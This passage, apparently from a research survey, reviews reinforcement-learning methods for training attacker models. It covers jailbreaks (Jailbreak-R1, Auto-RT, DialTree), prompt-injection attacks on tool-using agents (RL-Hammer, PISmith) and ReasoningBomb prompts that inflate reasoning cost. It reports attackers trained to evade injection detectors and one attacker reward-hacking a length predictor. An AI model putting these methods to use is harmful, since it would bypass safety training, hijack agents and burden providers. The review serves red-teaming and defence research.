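where the rank runs from 0 for the prompt most like the others to $n-1$ for the one least like them. Off-goal prompts get 0. The ranking averages two kinds of similarity, overlap in wording and closeness in an embedding space, so it can register some of the repetition that a word-overlap measure misses.

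Because the term depends on rank, it always separates the prompts in a group, even when they barely differ. It also always averages 0.5 across the on-goal prompts, so six near-copies earn as much in total as six unrelated prompts, and the attacker can't raise its average reward by becoming more varied overall. The term makes the prompt that differs most from the others in its group more likely, which works against whatever is common at the time. It compares prompts only within one goal, so an attacker that reused the same six approaches for every goal would not be penalized.

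The last stage uses 5,000 goals and brings in a target and a judge:

$$R_{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{div}} & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A failed attack now gets a reward of 0, however unusual it is, and a successful one gets between 1 and 2. Suppose all six prompts in a group stay on the goal and succeed. If only success were rewarded, each prompt would have an advantage of zero and the attacker would learn nothing from the group. With the diversity term, the rewards range from 1.0 to 2.0 and the advantages from −1.46 to +1.46, so the attacker becomes less likely to write its most typical attacks even though they work.

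The term seems to have slowed the loss of diversity without stopping it. Guo and colleagues report that the stages after the cold start generally made the attacker more successful and its prompts less diverse. Skipping the warm-up made the final attacker's prompts slightly less varied. The warm-up hardly changed the success rate, but it reduced the number of attempts needed per success, probably because fewer prompts strayed from the goal.

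### Weakened targets

The last stage's reward is sparse if the target rarely fails. Reason2Attack's process reward gave partial credit for near misses, but Guo and colleagues made the target easier to attack. They fine-tuned three copies of it on harmful answers for different lengths of time to weaken them, then trained the attacker against the weakest copy first and the strongest last.

To test the curriculum, Jailbreak-R1 also trained the warmed-up attacker directly against the original target. That attacker's reward fluctuated, while the reward under the curriculum climbed steadily. But an easier target should yield higher rewards even if the attacks are no better. A fairer test would compare how often the two finished attackers succeed against the original target.

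The main training run never used that original, because the team divided the 5,000 goals among the three copies. In a separate experiment, they trained the attacker further against Llama-2-7B. Its success rate on that model rose by 3.8%, so it had learned something about the model's weaknesses, but its success rate on Llama-3-8B fell by 4.3%.

The idea of weakened targets came from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-RT*, who used them differently. Their method has one model that invents general strategies and another that applies a strategy to a particular request. Only the first is trained, with an older reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, and it doesn't write out reasoning. Every attack goes to both the real target and a single weakened copy, and earns

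$$R_s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the weakened copy resists} \\ 1 & \text{if only the weakened copy fails} \\ 2 & \text{if both fail} \end{cases}$$

An attack that beats the real target therefore always scores higher than one that beats only the copy. In Jailbreak-R1, beating the current copy earns the full score, and the attacker has to find new attacks only when a stronger copy replaces it. Using one copy at a time takes less compute, since each attack needs one response instead of two.

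To choose the copy, Liu and colleagues made a series of progressively weaker ones and sent the same attacks to all of them. An attack that succeeds against one copy should also succeed against every weaker one. If it fails against a weaker copy, the extra fine-tuning has probably damaged the model in general, not just its safety training. For each copy, they calculated the share of attacks that first failed this way on that copy, and they chose the last copy before this share jumped. Attackers trained with weaker copies than that did no better against the real target.

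They measured success on the real target, so their experiments are better evidence that weakened copies help. They also tested an early-stopping rule, which ends an attempt with a penalty if the strategy repeats earlier ones or the prompt strays from the request. The figures below are averages over ten target models. Each success rate is for the 100 strategies that did best on the test requests themselves, so all the rates are somewhat inflated.

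| Training | Success rate | Similarity between strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 18.1% | 0.57 |
| With early stopping | 20.7% | 0.52 |
| With the weakened copy | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| With both | 36.0% | 0.50 |

The weakened copy raised success on all ten targets, but it also made the strategies more alike on seven of them. An easier reward apparently helps an attacker find a strategy that works and then repeat it. The copy helped far more when combined with a penalty for repetition than it did alone. The ICLR 2026 version of *Auto-RT* keeps both components but renames early stopping "Dynamic Strategy Pruning".

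Fine-tuning a weakened copy requires the target's weights. When those weights are unavailable, Liu and colleagues instead weakened the model by putting harmful examples in its prompt. In a simulation with Llama 3 70B, this version of the method succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

### With and without the cold start

Guo and colleagues trained a second attacker, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, that skipped the cold start and started with the warm-up. They tested both attackers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, against eight models released between 2023 and early 2025. AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier method that builds up a library of strategies, was the best competing method on average. The limit on attempts was five, at least for the last column. Higher diversity means the prompts were less similar.

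| Attacker | Average success | Average diversity | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 52.31% | 0.92 | 2.60 |
| Jailbreak-R1-Zero | 55.87% | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 65.19% | 0.98 | 2.05 |

The full method's success rate ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023, and was 62% on GPT-4o. These numbers are dated, but they are still useful for comparing the two versions because both were tested on the same targets with the same judge.

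The cold start added about nine points to the attack success rate, and it mattered even more for variety. Both versions were trained with the diversity reward, but the version without the cold start produced less varied attacks than AutoDAN-Turbo, which has no such reward. Most of Jailbreak-R1's variety seems to have come from the 2,000 cold-start examples, which the team had picked for their differences. A reward can favour an unusual approach only if the attacker tries it.

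Jailbreak-R1-Zero succeeded less often than the full method but needed fewer attempts per success. The full method may be no slower on requests that both can manage, with a higher average only because it also succeeds late on requests where Jailbreak-R1-Zero never does. The two averages cover different requests, because they must leave out those on which an attacker never succeeded. Counting those as five attempts each would push Jailbreak-R1-Zero's figure above 2. If the full method was just as quick on the share of requests that both could manage, its extra nine percentage points of successes would have to average about four attempts each to produce its 2.05 average. That is plausible for harder requests, given the limit of five attempts.

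Variety should help most when an attacker gets many tries, because a repeated prompt usually fails for the same reason. Jailbreak-R1's success rate kept rising as the number of queries per request increased to 20, and it stayed ahead of the other methods. Guo and colleagues say those methods could not produce new prompts in later rounds.

Jailbreak-R1's diversity score combines wording and meaning, much like its training reward, so the attacker was trained on something close to the metric used to evaluate it. Comparing wording and meaning doesn't show whether two prompts rely on the same trick, so PIPETTE, a method from November 2026, measures variety by technique.

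### Tests by other teams

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) ran the published Jailbreak-R1 model against a target they chose, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They sampled 1,024 prompts, counted each one once, and grouped the successful ones by similarity to count the distinct attacks. Only about 75 prompts (7.36%) succeeded, but nearly all of these were distinct. An attacker trained with PPO for success alone had a 92% success rate but produced only three distinct attacks.

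The 7.36% can't be compared directly with the original 65.19% because the target, the judge and the instructions to the attacker all differed, and there were no repeat attempts. The PPO attacker had also trained on this target, while Jailbreak-R1 had not. The difference in variety is more informative and supports Guo and colleagues' main claim.

Kwon and colleagues' own method reached both goals, with 134 distinct attacks and a 93% success rate. Training aims to make each prompt's probability proportional to its reward, so ten equally good attacks should be equally likely. The method has no separate diversity term.

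They also fine-tuned copies of the target to refuse each method's attacks. Of their own attacks, 56% still succeeded against the copy trained on Jailbreak-R1's, but less than 1% of Jailbreak-R1's attacks succeeded against the copy trained on theirs. Part of this gap must come from their attacker having been trained against the target. Even so, 75 successful attacks that all differ from one another can miss a large part of a model's weaknesses.

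### Whether a simpler reward would do

Padmakumar and colleagues (April 2026) used a much simpler three-level reward to train an attacker for arbitrary goals. Its success rate on the training goals rose from 34% to 85%. In a pilot study with one goal at a time, they found no substantial difference between rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 for unusable, failed and successful attacks and rewards of −0.2, 0 and 1.

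This is weak evidence about whether elaborate rewards are worthwhile. GRPO compares attacks only within a group, so the two versions give identical advantages in any group without unusable output. In the main experiments, which had many goals, the version with −0.2 did better in validation, however.

Their experiment with a diversity reward is a better test. Each attack received extra reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one training run, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised success on new goals and made the successful attacks more varied. When they added it to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. They ran each configuration only once and could not explain the collapse. Their reward differed from Jailbreak-R1's in a way that may matter. They added the diversity reward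 to the success reward with equal weight, so a failed attack could still receive some reward for being unusual, whereas a failed attack receives none in Jailbreak-R1's last stage.

Their attacks were nearly as varied after training as before, even without a diversity reward. A larger model had written many specific examples of each goal and many ways to disguise a request, and the team combined these into more than 36,000 different instructions for the attacker. Like Jailbreak-R1's cold start, these instructions supplied variety from outside the reward.

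### From single prompts to conversations

Jailbreak-R1 attacks with a single prompt. It can try again, but it can't read the target's answer and adjust, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) presents DialTree, which attacks over a conversation of up to five turns. At each turn, the attacker reasons about the goal and the conversation so far, then writes its next message. The target sees only the messages, not the reasoning.

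The cold start used 397 conversations with reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes four possible messages at each turn and the target answers each, so the conversation branches into a tree. The method discards branches that are badly formatted or off topic, then keeps a random selection if too many remain. A finished conversation earns a reward of 1 if it contains a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares conversations that started from the same goal.

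The reward is as simple as possible, but discarding off-topic branches serves the same purpose as Jailbreak-R1's consistency term. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing all the checks on branches lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on average, and replacing the tree with separate conversations lowered it by about 10.

Reinforcement learning also damaged the output format the attacker had learned in the cold start, and the share of malformed outputs rose from almost none to over 70%. When a conversation failed, the update made all of the attacker's tokens in it less likely, including the markers that separate reasoning from message. The team fixed this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever a conversation's advantage was negative.

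DialTree trained only against a model with one billion parameters, yet it succeeded 85.0% of the time on five commercial models and 85.5% on five open ones, all from 2024 and 2025. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues ran Jailbreak-R1 on the same requests and got 53.9% and 55.9%. Jailbreak-R1 did better than DialTree only on Grok-4, with 76% compared with 75%. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores.

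Much of DialTree's advantage comes from the later turns. Its success rate rose from 26% of conversations after the first message to 60% after the fourth. The main ablations all kept the written reasoning, so they don't separate the benefit of planning in writing from the benefit of seeing the target's replies. DialTree's reward has no term for variety either. The team read conversations and found strategies that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which shows that the attacker explored, but not how evenly it used those strategies.

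Allowing seven turns instead of five slightly lowered the success rate. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues suspect that one reward at the end of a long conversation is too sparse to learn from, and suggest rewarding intermediate steps.

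## ReasoningBomb: short prompts that make a model reason too long

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to waste a target's computing time instead of extracting forbidden content. The attacker writes puzzles that contain nothing harmful but make reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, reason for much longer than usual. Many chatbot subscriptions charge a fixed fee and limit only the number of messages, so the company running the model pays for the extra computation. Other users may also have to wait.

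A denial-of-service attack makes a service slow or unavailable. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical attacks usually flood a network with traffic, whereas a latency attack uses one ordinary-looking request that causes a great deal of computation. Limits on the number or size of requests often fail to stop latency attacks.

### Short prompts and long responses

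Liu and colleagues limit the length of the prompt and maximise the length of the response. They measure the result by an amplification ratio, with all lengths in tokens:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{L_{\text{reasoning}} + L_{\text{answer}}}{L_{\text{prompt}}}$$

A 60-token prompt that produces an 18,000-token response has a ratio of 300.

ReasoningBomb also argues that the shortest prompts cost the provider the most, but this does not follow from its cost model when the provider caps the response length. If two prompts both push the target to the cap, the shorter one has the higher ratio of output to input tokens, but the longer one costs slightly more because the target has more prompt to process. The proof combines a result for a fixed prompt length with one for a varying prompt length. An attacker with a limited number of messages should care about the total tokens per message, regardless of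 the ratio.

### Fine-tuning to a token budget

The team trained three attackers from Qwen3-8B, with prompt budgets of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. For the cold start, they fine-tuned each attacker on 100 examples of reasoning followed by a puzzle. The original Qwen3-8B wrote the examples, and when a puzzle was the wrong length, a second model shortened or expanded it. After this fine-tuning, more than 90% of each attacker's prompts were valid.

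The team did not check whether the example puzzles caused long reasoning, so this stage mainly teaches length and format. They argue that without it, reinforcement learning would have to teach the length budget and the attack at once, and many early outputs would be invalid. They did not test an attacker trained without this stage.

### Predicting the length of the reasoning

Rewarding the attacker in the second stage for the actual length of the target's reasoning would slow training as the attacker improves, because stronger prompts make the target take longer to respond. In a test with seven increasingly strong prompts, response time rose from 23 to 191 seconds. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), which describes an attack that queries a reasoning model for every evaluation, lists the time this takes as a limitation.

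Liu and colleagues therefore used a surrogate reward, a prediction of reasoning length that takes less compute than measuring it. An open 32-billion-parameter model stands in for the target. It processes the prompt without generating a response, and a small neural network predicts the reasoning length from the model's internal state after the prompt's last token. To train this network, the team ran about 1,000 of the untrained attacker's puzzles through the stand-in model and recorded the reasoning lengths, stopping each response at 16,384 tokens.

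GRPO then trains the attacker on groups of eight prompts, with the reward

$$R = \frac{\hat{\ell} - 6}{2} + (1 - \bar{s})$$

where $\hat{\ell}$ is the natural logarithm of the predicted length and $\bar{s}$ is the prompt's average similarity to the others in its group. A prompt that exceeds the budget or lacks the required reasoning format gets 0. Because of the logarithm, a prediction of 8,000 tokens earns 1.49 and one of 16,000 earns 1.84. The attacker can gain the same 0.35 by making a prompt less similar to the rest of its group. Unlike in Jailbreak-R1's last stage, a prompt can earn the diversity reward even if the attack is weak, here meaning that its predicted reasoning is short.

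The paper reports that a prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds, over 400,000 times faster than generating the seven responses. That figure probably leaves out the time the stand-in model takes to read the prompt, since loading 32 billion parameters from memory should alone take several milliseconds on the server used. Even with that step, prediction would be far faster than generating a full response.

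The predictor also requires about 1,000 full responses up front. If each training step used one group of eight prompts, as the description suggests, a single attacker trained on about 1,200 prompts. The predictor therefore saves much less for one attacker than the speed-up implies, though the saving grows as more attackers reuse it.

### When the attacker optimises a prediction

An attacker trained to maximize the predicted length of the target's reasoning may find prompts that raise the prediction without making the target reason for longer. This would be reward hacking that exploits the predictor instead of a judge.

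Liu and colleagues compared predicted with actual lengths and found a correlation of 0.75 on puzzles used to train the predictor and 0.56 on held-out ones. The correlation was also 0.56 for a different model, Qwen3-32B. Given two held-out puzzles, the predictor picked the one with the longer reasoning 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be accurate enough for GRPO, which only compares prompts within a group.

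However, the comparison excludes responses that reached the 16,384-token cap, which are the ones the attacker wants. The puzzles also came from a model that had not been trained against the predictor, so the test could not reveal prompts that exploit the predictor's errors.

The training curves suggest that this was a problem. The predictor's training data contained no length above 16,384 tokens, which corresponds to a length reward of about 1.85, but all three attackers finished with rewards well above that. The table converts their final rewards back into tokens and compares them with the average reasoning length across the eight reasoning models in the main tests.

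| Prompt budget | Final length reward | Predicted reasoning tokens | Actual reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.80 | about 109,000 | 17,995 |
| 256 | 2.65 | about 81,000 | 19,263 |
| 512 | 3.46 | about 408,000 | 17,727 |

The predicted and actual figures are not directly comparable, because the tests used other models and capped their responses. But the order of the attackers is exactly reversed, so the one with the highest prediction caused the least reasoning. Three attackers with similar results are too few to prove much, though at least some of the late gain in reward probably came from exploiting the predictor. The predictor was still useful, since the untrained attacker's puzzles caused only 11,956 reasoning tokens on average. Measuring actual lengths at several points in training would have shown when it stopped helping.

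### Results on ten models

The targets were seven open models, two of which do not have a separate reasoning phase, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each attacker wrote 150 prompts, and the team ran each prompt three times. To limit the load on commercial services, they used only a tenth of the prompts there, or 15 per attacker. These are averages over all ten targets, with reasoning and answer combined:

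| Source of prompts | Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 32 | 1,158 | 36 |
| Competition maths problems (AIME 2024) | 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
| AutoDoS, an earlier attack | 5,215 | 11,585 | 2 |
| Untrained attacker, reasoning off | 270 | 13,904 | 51 |
| Untrained attacker, reasoning on | 170 | 12,201 | 72 |
| ReasoningBomb, 128-token budget | 59 | 17,096 | 287 |
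| ReasoningBomb, 256-token budget | 180 | 18,759 | 104 |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token budget | 375 | 17,570 | 47 |

ReasoningBomb's main average of 18,759 tokens is 35% above the best baseline, which was an untrained Qwen3-8B writing puzzles with its reasoning switched off. Switching its reasoning on made the responses to its puzzles shorter, although the puzzles were shorter too. In Jailbreak-R1, reasoning did not help the untrained attacker either. Liu and colleagues did not train an attacker without reasoning, so it is unknown how the chain of thought affects a trained attacker. They also give no attack results for the fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning.

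The highest amplification ratio, 287, and the highest token count came from different attackers. The 287 ratio is four times that of the untrained attacker with reasoning on, mostly because the prompts were about 2.9 times shorter. The responses were only 1.4 times longer.

The results varied widely by target. On Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, the 128-token attacker's prompts led to responses averaging 32,530 tokens, just below the cap of 32,768. On GPT-5, responses to the 256-token attacker averaged 6,783 tokens, barely more than the 6,400 for the untrained attacker with reasoning off. On Claude, AutoDoS caused longer responses than any of the three attackers, at 32,285 tokens, but it needed very long prompts.

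In *SMTrap*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran ReasoningBomb on seven newer models while testing their own rival attack. ReasoningBomb averaged 26,411 tokens, slightly fewer than AutoDoS's 27,860. Its results varied widely by model, from 69,644 tokens on DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 5,739 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 2,491 on GPT-5.5. The researchers had an interest in the older attacks doing badly, but the low figure for GPT-5.5 fits the earlier result on GPT-5.

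### The diversity term

The only reward term that Liu and colleagues varied was diversity. They measured the average similarity between prompts in a group, where 1 means practically identical:

| Weight on diversity | 128-token budget | 256-token budget | 512-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Without the term, all three attackers collapsed to nearly a single prompt. A weight of 0.5 did not prevent this at the smallest budget. One possible reason is that a group of identical prompts gives GRPO no training signal, so it cannot restore variety once the attacker has collapsed.

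The experiment measured only similarity, so it doesn't show whether variety made the attacks weaker or stronger.

### Detection

The team tested detection with the 512-token attacker against Qwen3-32B. One filter flagged prompts with unusually high perplexity, and GPT-4o judged both the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together, these checks caught 1.6% of the attacks, compared with every AutoDoS prompt.

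Training explains little of this, since the same filters caught only 1.6% of the untrained attacker's puzzles with reasoning off and 2.7% with it on. The reward has no stealthiness term, unlike Reason2Attack's, and a puzzle written in ordinary language already looks like a legitimate request. GPT-4o's instructions for judging prompts listed puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal. The filters also flagged 1.1% of the competition maths problems, so they hardly distinguished attacks from hard questions.

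### Limits on reasoning and their costs

A cap on response length limits the damage from an attack without having to detect it. Liu and colleagues simulated a server where 10% of requests were attacks. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens, the attacks took 64.3% of the computing time and halved the number of legitimate requests served per minute. Lowering the cap to about 4,000 tokens reduced the attacks' share of computing time to 27.4%.

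The simulation probably overstates the damage on a typical service, because the legitimate requests were all short factual questions and the server handled one request at a time. If the legitimate requests had been competition maths problems, the attacks would have accounted for only about 15% of the tokens, judging by the averages in the results table.

DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on those maths problems, so a 4,000-token cap would cut off many useful responses. A 32,000-token cap would leave most of them intact, but it would also let the average attack run to completion.

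Some providers need a cap on reasoning length even without attackers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that sometimes reasoned indefinitely on benchmark questions until the team imposed a budget of 32,000 tokens. A lower limit might do less harm than expected. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, further reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. However, easier problems reached this point sooner, so no single limit suits every question.

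Stopping each response at its own best point is also difficult. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a method that learns when to stop, struggles to do this on very hard questions, where a model may need to keep reasoning after its first answer to correct itself. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention patterns to distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and endless loops, then adjusts the attention instead of cutting the response short. This reduced the share of responses that looped by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, with little harm to ordinary performance. A prompt that causes long but coherent reasoning may be harder to handle than one that causes a loop.

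Other defences work outside the model. *PD3F* (2025) groups requests by expected resource use, reorders the queue and shortens the output of suspicious requests. Yang and colleagues sent two kinds of logic puzzle to an ordinary solver program, which cut GPT-5.5's token use by 90% on their own attack. This defence protects only against problems the solver can handle.

Liu and colleagues proposed two further defences but did not test them. The first is to store computation from prompts that have already caused long reasoning. Reusing the computation from reading a prompt would save little, because the prompts are short and nearly all the computation goes into the response. Returning a stored answer would save much more, but only when an attacker repeats a prompt or sends a close copy. The second defence is adversarial training, which would teach the target to reason more briefly on such prompts.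 Gu and colleagues caution that methods for shortening reasoning have not yet been shown to withstand attackers who adapt to them.

Providers could also limit subscriptions by tokens instead of messages. Each long response would then use up more of the attacker's allowance, but people with hard questions would also run out sooner.

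## Prompt injection when almost every attempt fails

ReasoningBomb's reward was graded, so the attacker could learn even from weak prompts. With prompt injection, the reward is usually all or nothing. The typical target is an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or online banking. The attack succeeds only if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wants, with the right details. A program can check this, so the verdict is more reliable than with jailbreaks. But Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* (2026) that random attempts almost never produce the required call, so ordinary training has almost no successes to learn from.

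Three studies tackled this problem: RL-Hammer (October 2025), PISmith (March 2026) and *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026). PISmith tested its method against RL-Hammer, and *Climbing the Hill* tested its method against both.

### Why training stalls

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. *Climbing the Hill* calls a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each of $K$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $s$, they all fail with probability $(1-s)^K$ and all succeed with probability $s^K$. The chance that a group is informative is therefore

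$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

The probability that a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure is about 0.99 when half of all attempts succeed. It falls to 0.08 when one attempt in 100 succeeds, and to 0.0008, or one group in 1,250, when one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. When $s$ is small, the formula is close to $Ks$, so doubling the group size doubles both the chance of an informative group and the number of attempts. The attacker still needs about $1/s$ attempts per informative group. RL-Hammer's training run made 40 passes over 310 attack goals, for a total of 12,400 groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, only about ten of those groups would have been informative.

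The average success rate can also be misleading, because $s$ differs between tasks. An attacker that always succeeds on 1% of tasks and never on the rest has an average of 1%, but none of its groups are informative.

### RL-Hammer: an easy target alongside the hard one

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained Llama-3.1-8B without a cold start to rewrite an attacker's goal as an injection. They tested it on InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. With plain GRPO, the attack success rate reached about 60% against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of the same model fine-tuned to ignore instructions in the material it reads.

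Training on the easy model first and then switching to the hard one also failed, because the attacker had become too specialised. But partway through training on the easy model, it occasionally wrote an attack that worked on the hard one too. Wen and colleagues therefore sent every attack to both models from the start, with the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both targets fail} \\ \alpha & \text{if only the hard target fails} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if only the easy target fails} \\ 0 & \text{if both resist} \end{cases}$$

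where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This resembles Auto-RT's use of a weakened copy, except that the easy target need not be related to the hard one. The same Llama model served as the easy target in attacks on GPT-4o and Claude.

The easy target stops helping once every attack in a group beats it and none beats the hard target, because all the rewards then equal $1-\alpha$ and the advantages are zero again. The attacker has to find an attack that works on the hard target before its attacks on the easy one always succeed.

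The team also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, because even a small one held the attacker back. They rewarded the attacker only when it marked off its prompt in the required format, because outputs otherwise became long and repetitive. When they tried a separate bonus for correct formatting, the attacker quickly learned to earn it and neglected the attack, so partial credit can do harm when the rewarded condition is easy to meet and has little to do with success.

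The table gives success rates on 100 held-out cases, apparently with one attempt at each. The first column of results shows the best attack that didn't use reinforcement learning.

| Target | Best other attack | Trained on the easy target only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
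| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 77% |

The paper claims at least 80% on every target, but its own results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower. For GPT-5, the hardest OpenAI target, the team also included GPT-5-mini in training as an intermediate model.

InjecAgent is an easy setting for the attacker because the agent has few tools to choose from. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools of a simulated workplace, bank or travel service, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the drop is due to the agents' own limits, since GPT-4o completed only 63% of the same goals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, when they came directly from the user.

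RL-Hammer also showed severe mode collapse. An attacker often placed the same sentences around any goal, and Wen and colleagues note that one could then discard the model and reuse the sentences. They tried four measures of variety as extra rewards. Each attacker scored well on the measure it was trained with, but a manual check found mostly the same strategy with superficial changes, such as different capitalisation or irrelevant added text. Anyone training a defence on these attacks, as the PIPETTE project later did, would have to account for their lack of variety.

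Detectors did not make up for the targets' weakness. Two prompt-injection classifiers caught 16% and 17% of RL-Hammer's attacks, and GPT-4o-mini, used as a third detector, caught 85%. When the team added a reward for evading GPT-4o-mini, the detection rates of all three fell to zero, while 97% of attacks still succeeded. The paper doesn't report how often the detectors flagged harmless text.

### PISmith: keeping the attacker exploring

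*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains its attacker against only the defended target and changes how the attacker learns. It identifies two problems with plain GRPO when successes are rare.

The first problem is that the attacker overfits to the few prompts that work. Its entropy falls as it concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer next words, and soon it writes nearly the same prompt every time. PISmith adds a bonus for higher entropy, which is strongest when the average reward is low and weakens as attacks succeed. The bonus switches off above a set level of entropy, because otherwise the attacker would drift into random text.

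The usual drift penalty already contains an entropy term, since for an attacker $\pi$ and its reference copy it can be written as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \mathcal{H}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Minimising the first term keeps the attacker's output varied, while minimising the second pulls the attacker back toward an ordinary chatbot with little knowledge of attacks. RL-Hammer dropped both terms, whereas PISmith keeps the first. This may help explain why RL-Hammer converged so readily on a single pattern.

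The second problem is that the many failures in a group outweigh what the attacker could learn from one success. PISmith multiplies the advantage of each successful prompt by

$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

whenever the group's average reward $\bar r$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Suppose one attempt in a group of 15 succeeds. GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.74 and each failure −0.27, so the 14 failures together carry exactly as much weight as the success. With the paper's settings ($\gamma_{\max}=5$ and $\tau=0.5$), the multiplier is about 4.5 and the success counts for 16.7.

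Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100 question-answering examples. They then tested it on 13 sets of tasks, including summarising documents and answering questions from long texts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the target had followed the injected instruction, so these results depend on a model's judgement, unlike those on agents. Averaged over the 13 sets, the single-attempt success rates against Meta-SecAlign-8B were:

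| Attacker | Success, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| PISmith without the reweighting | 57% |
| Full PISmith | 87% |

Most of the improvement came from the entropy bonus. Reweighting added 30 points when the attacker was still exploring but almost nothing when it was not, which makes sense because extra weight on rare successes can only help once one occurs. When every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, and multiplying them by a weight leaves them at zero.

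With ten attempts, PISmith succeeded in practically every case. It also used fewer queries in total than RL-Hammer (32,000 compared with 47,000), because RL-Hammer queries two targets during training.

*Learning to Inject* can give failed attempts different rewards, which is closer to the partial credit in Reason2Attack. It uses a learned comparison to score each attempt against the best one so far. The method succeeded 21.88% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, where fixed templates never succeeded. Chen and colleagues report results competitive with RL-Hammer's, with fewer queries and less access to the target's environment.

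### Defences that had looked strong

PISmith also attacked an ordinary Qwen3 model protected by seven add-on defences. Two of these only added reminders to the model's instructions and had almost no effect. The table covers the other five. PromptArmor and DataFilter try to remove injected text, while PIGuard, PromptGuard and DataSentinel try to detect it. The fixed attack is the better of two hand-written ones. The search method repeatedly rewrites its prompt for each case, using a library of strategies.

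| Defence | Task accuracy without attacks | Fixed attack | Search | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 45% | 52% | 63% |

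PIGuard stops about three-quarters of fixed attacks with little damage to ordinary work, but it stops fewer than one in five attacks from a trained attacker, so testing it only with fixed attacks would overstate its protection. The two most robust defences also did the most damage to ordinary work, and Yin and colleagues found none that was both robust and harmless to the user's task.

However, search exposed these defences without a trained attacker. It did about as well as a single attempt from PISmith, although it takes many queries per case (114 on average against Meta-SecAlign). Training made the biggest difference against Meta-SecAlign, where the same search method succeeded only 21% of the time.

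PISmith was less successful on realistic agents. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, it succeeded on 24% of single attempts after training on one domain. Adding training tasks from a second benchmark raised this to 52%, so the narrow training data partly explains the lower rate.

### Climbing from one target to the next

*Climbing the Hill*, which comes from the same group as PISmith, reports that neither PISmith nor RL-Hammer succeeded even once against two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna and the more robust Terra. There were therefore no rare successes to reweight. Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against its own automated attacker.

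The solution was to train the attacker, again the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with PISmith against a model it can sometimes beat, then against a more robust one, keeping the tasks and learning method the same. This curriculum needs only access to other commercial models, whereas Jailbreak-R1's curriculum of weakened copies required the target's weights.

The benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 test cases in three domains:

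| Training sequence | Success, one attempt | Success, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *Tested on Luna* | | |
| Luna only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
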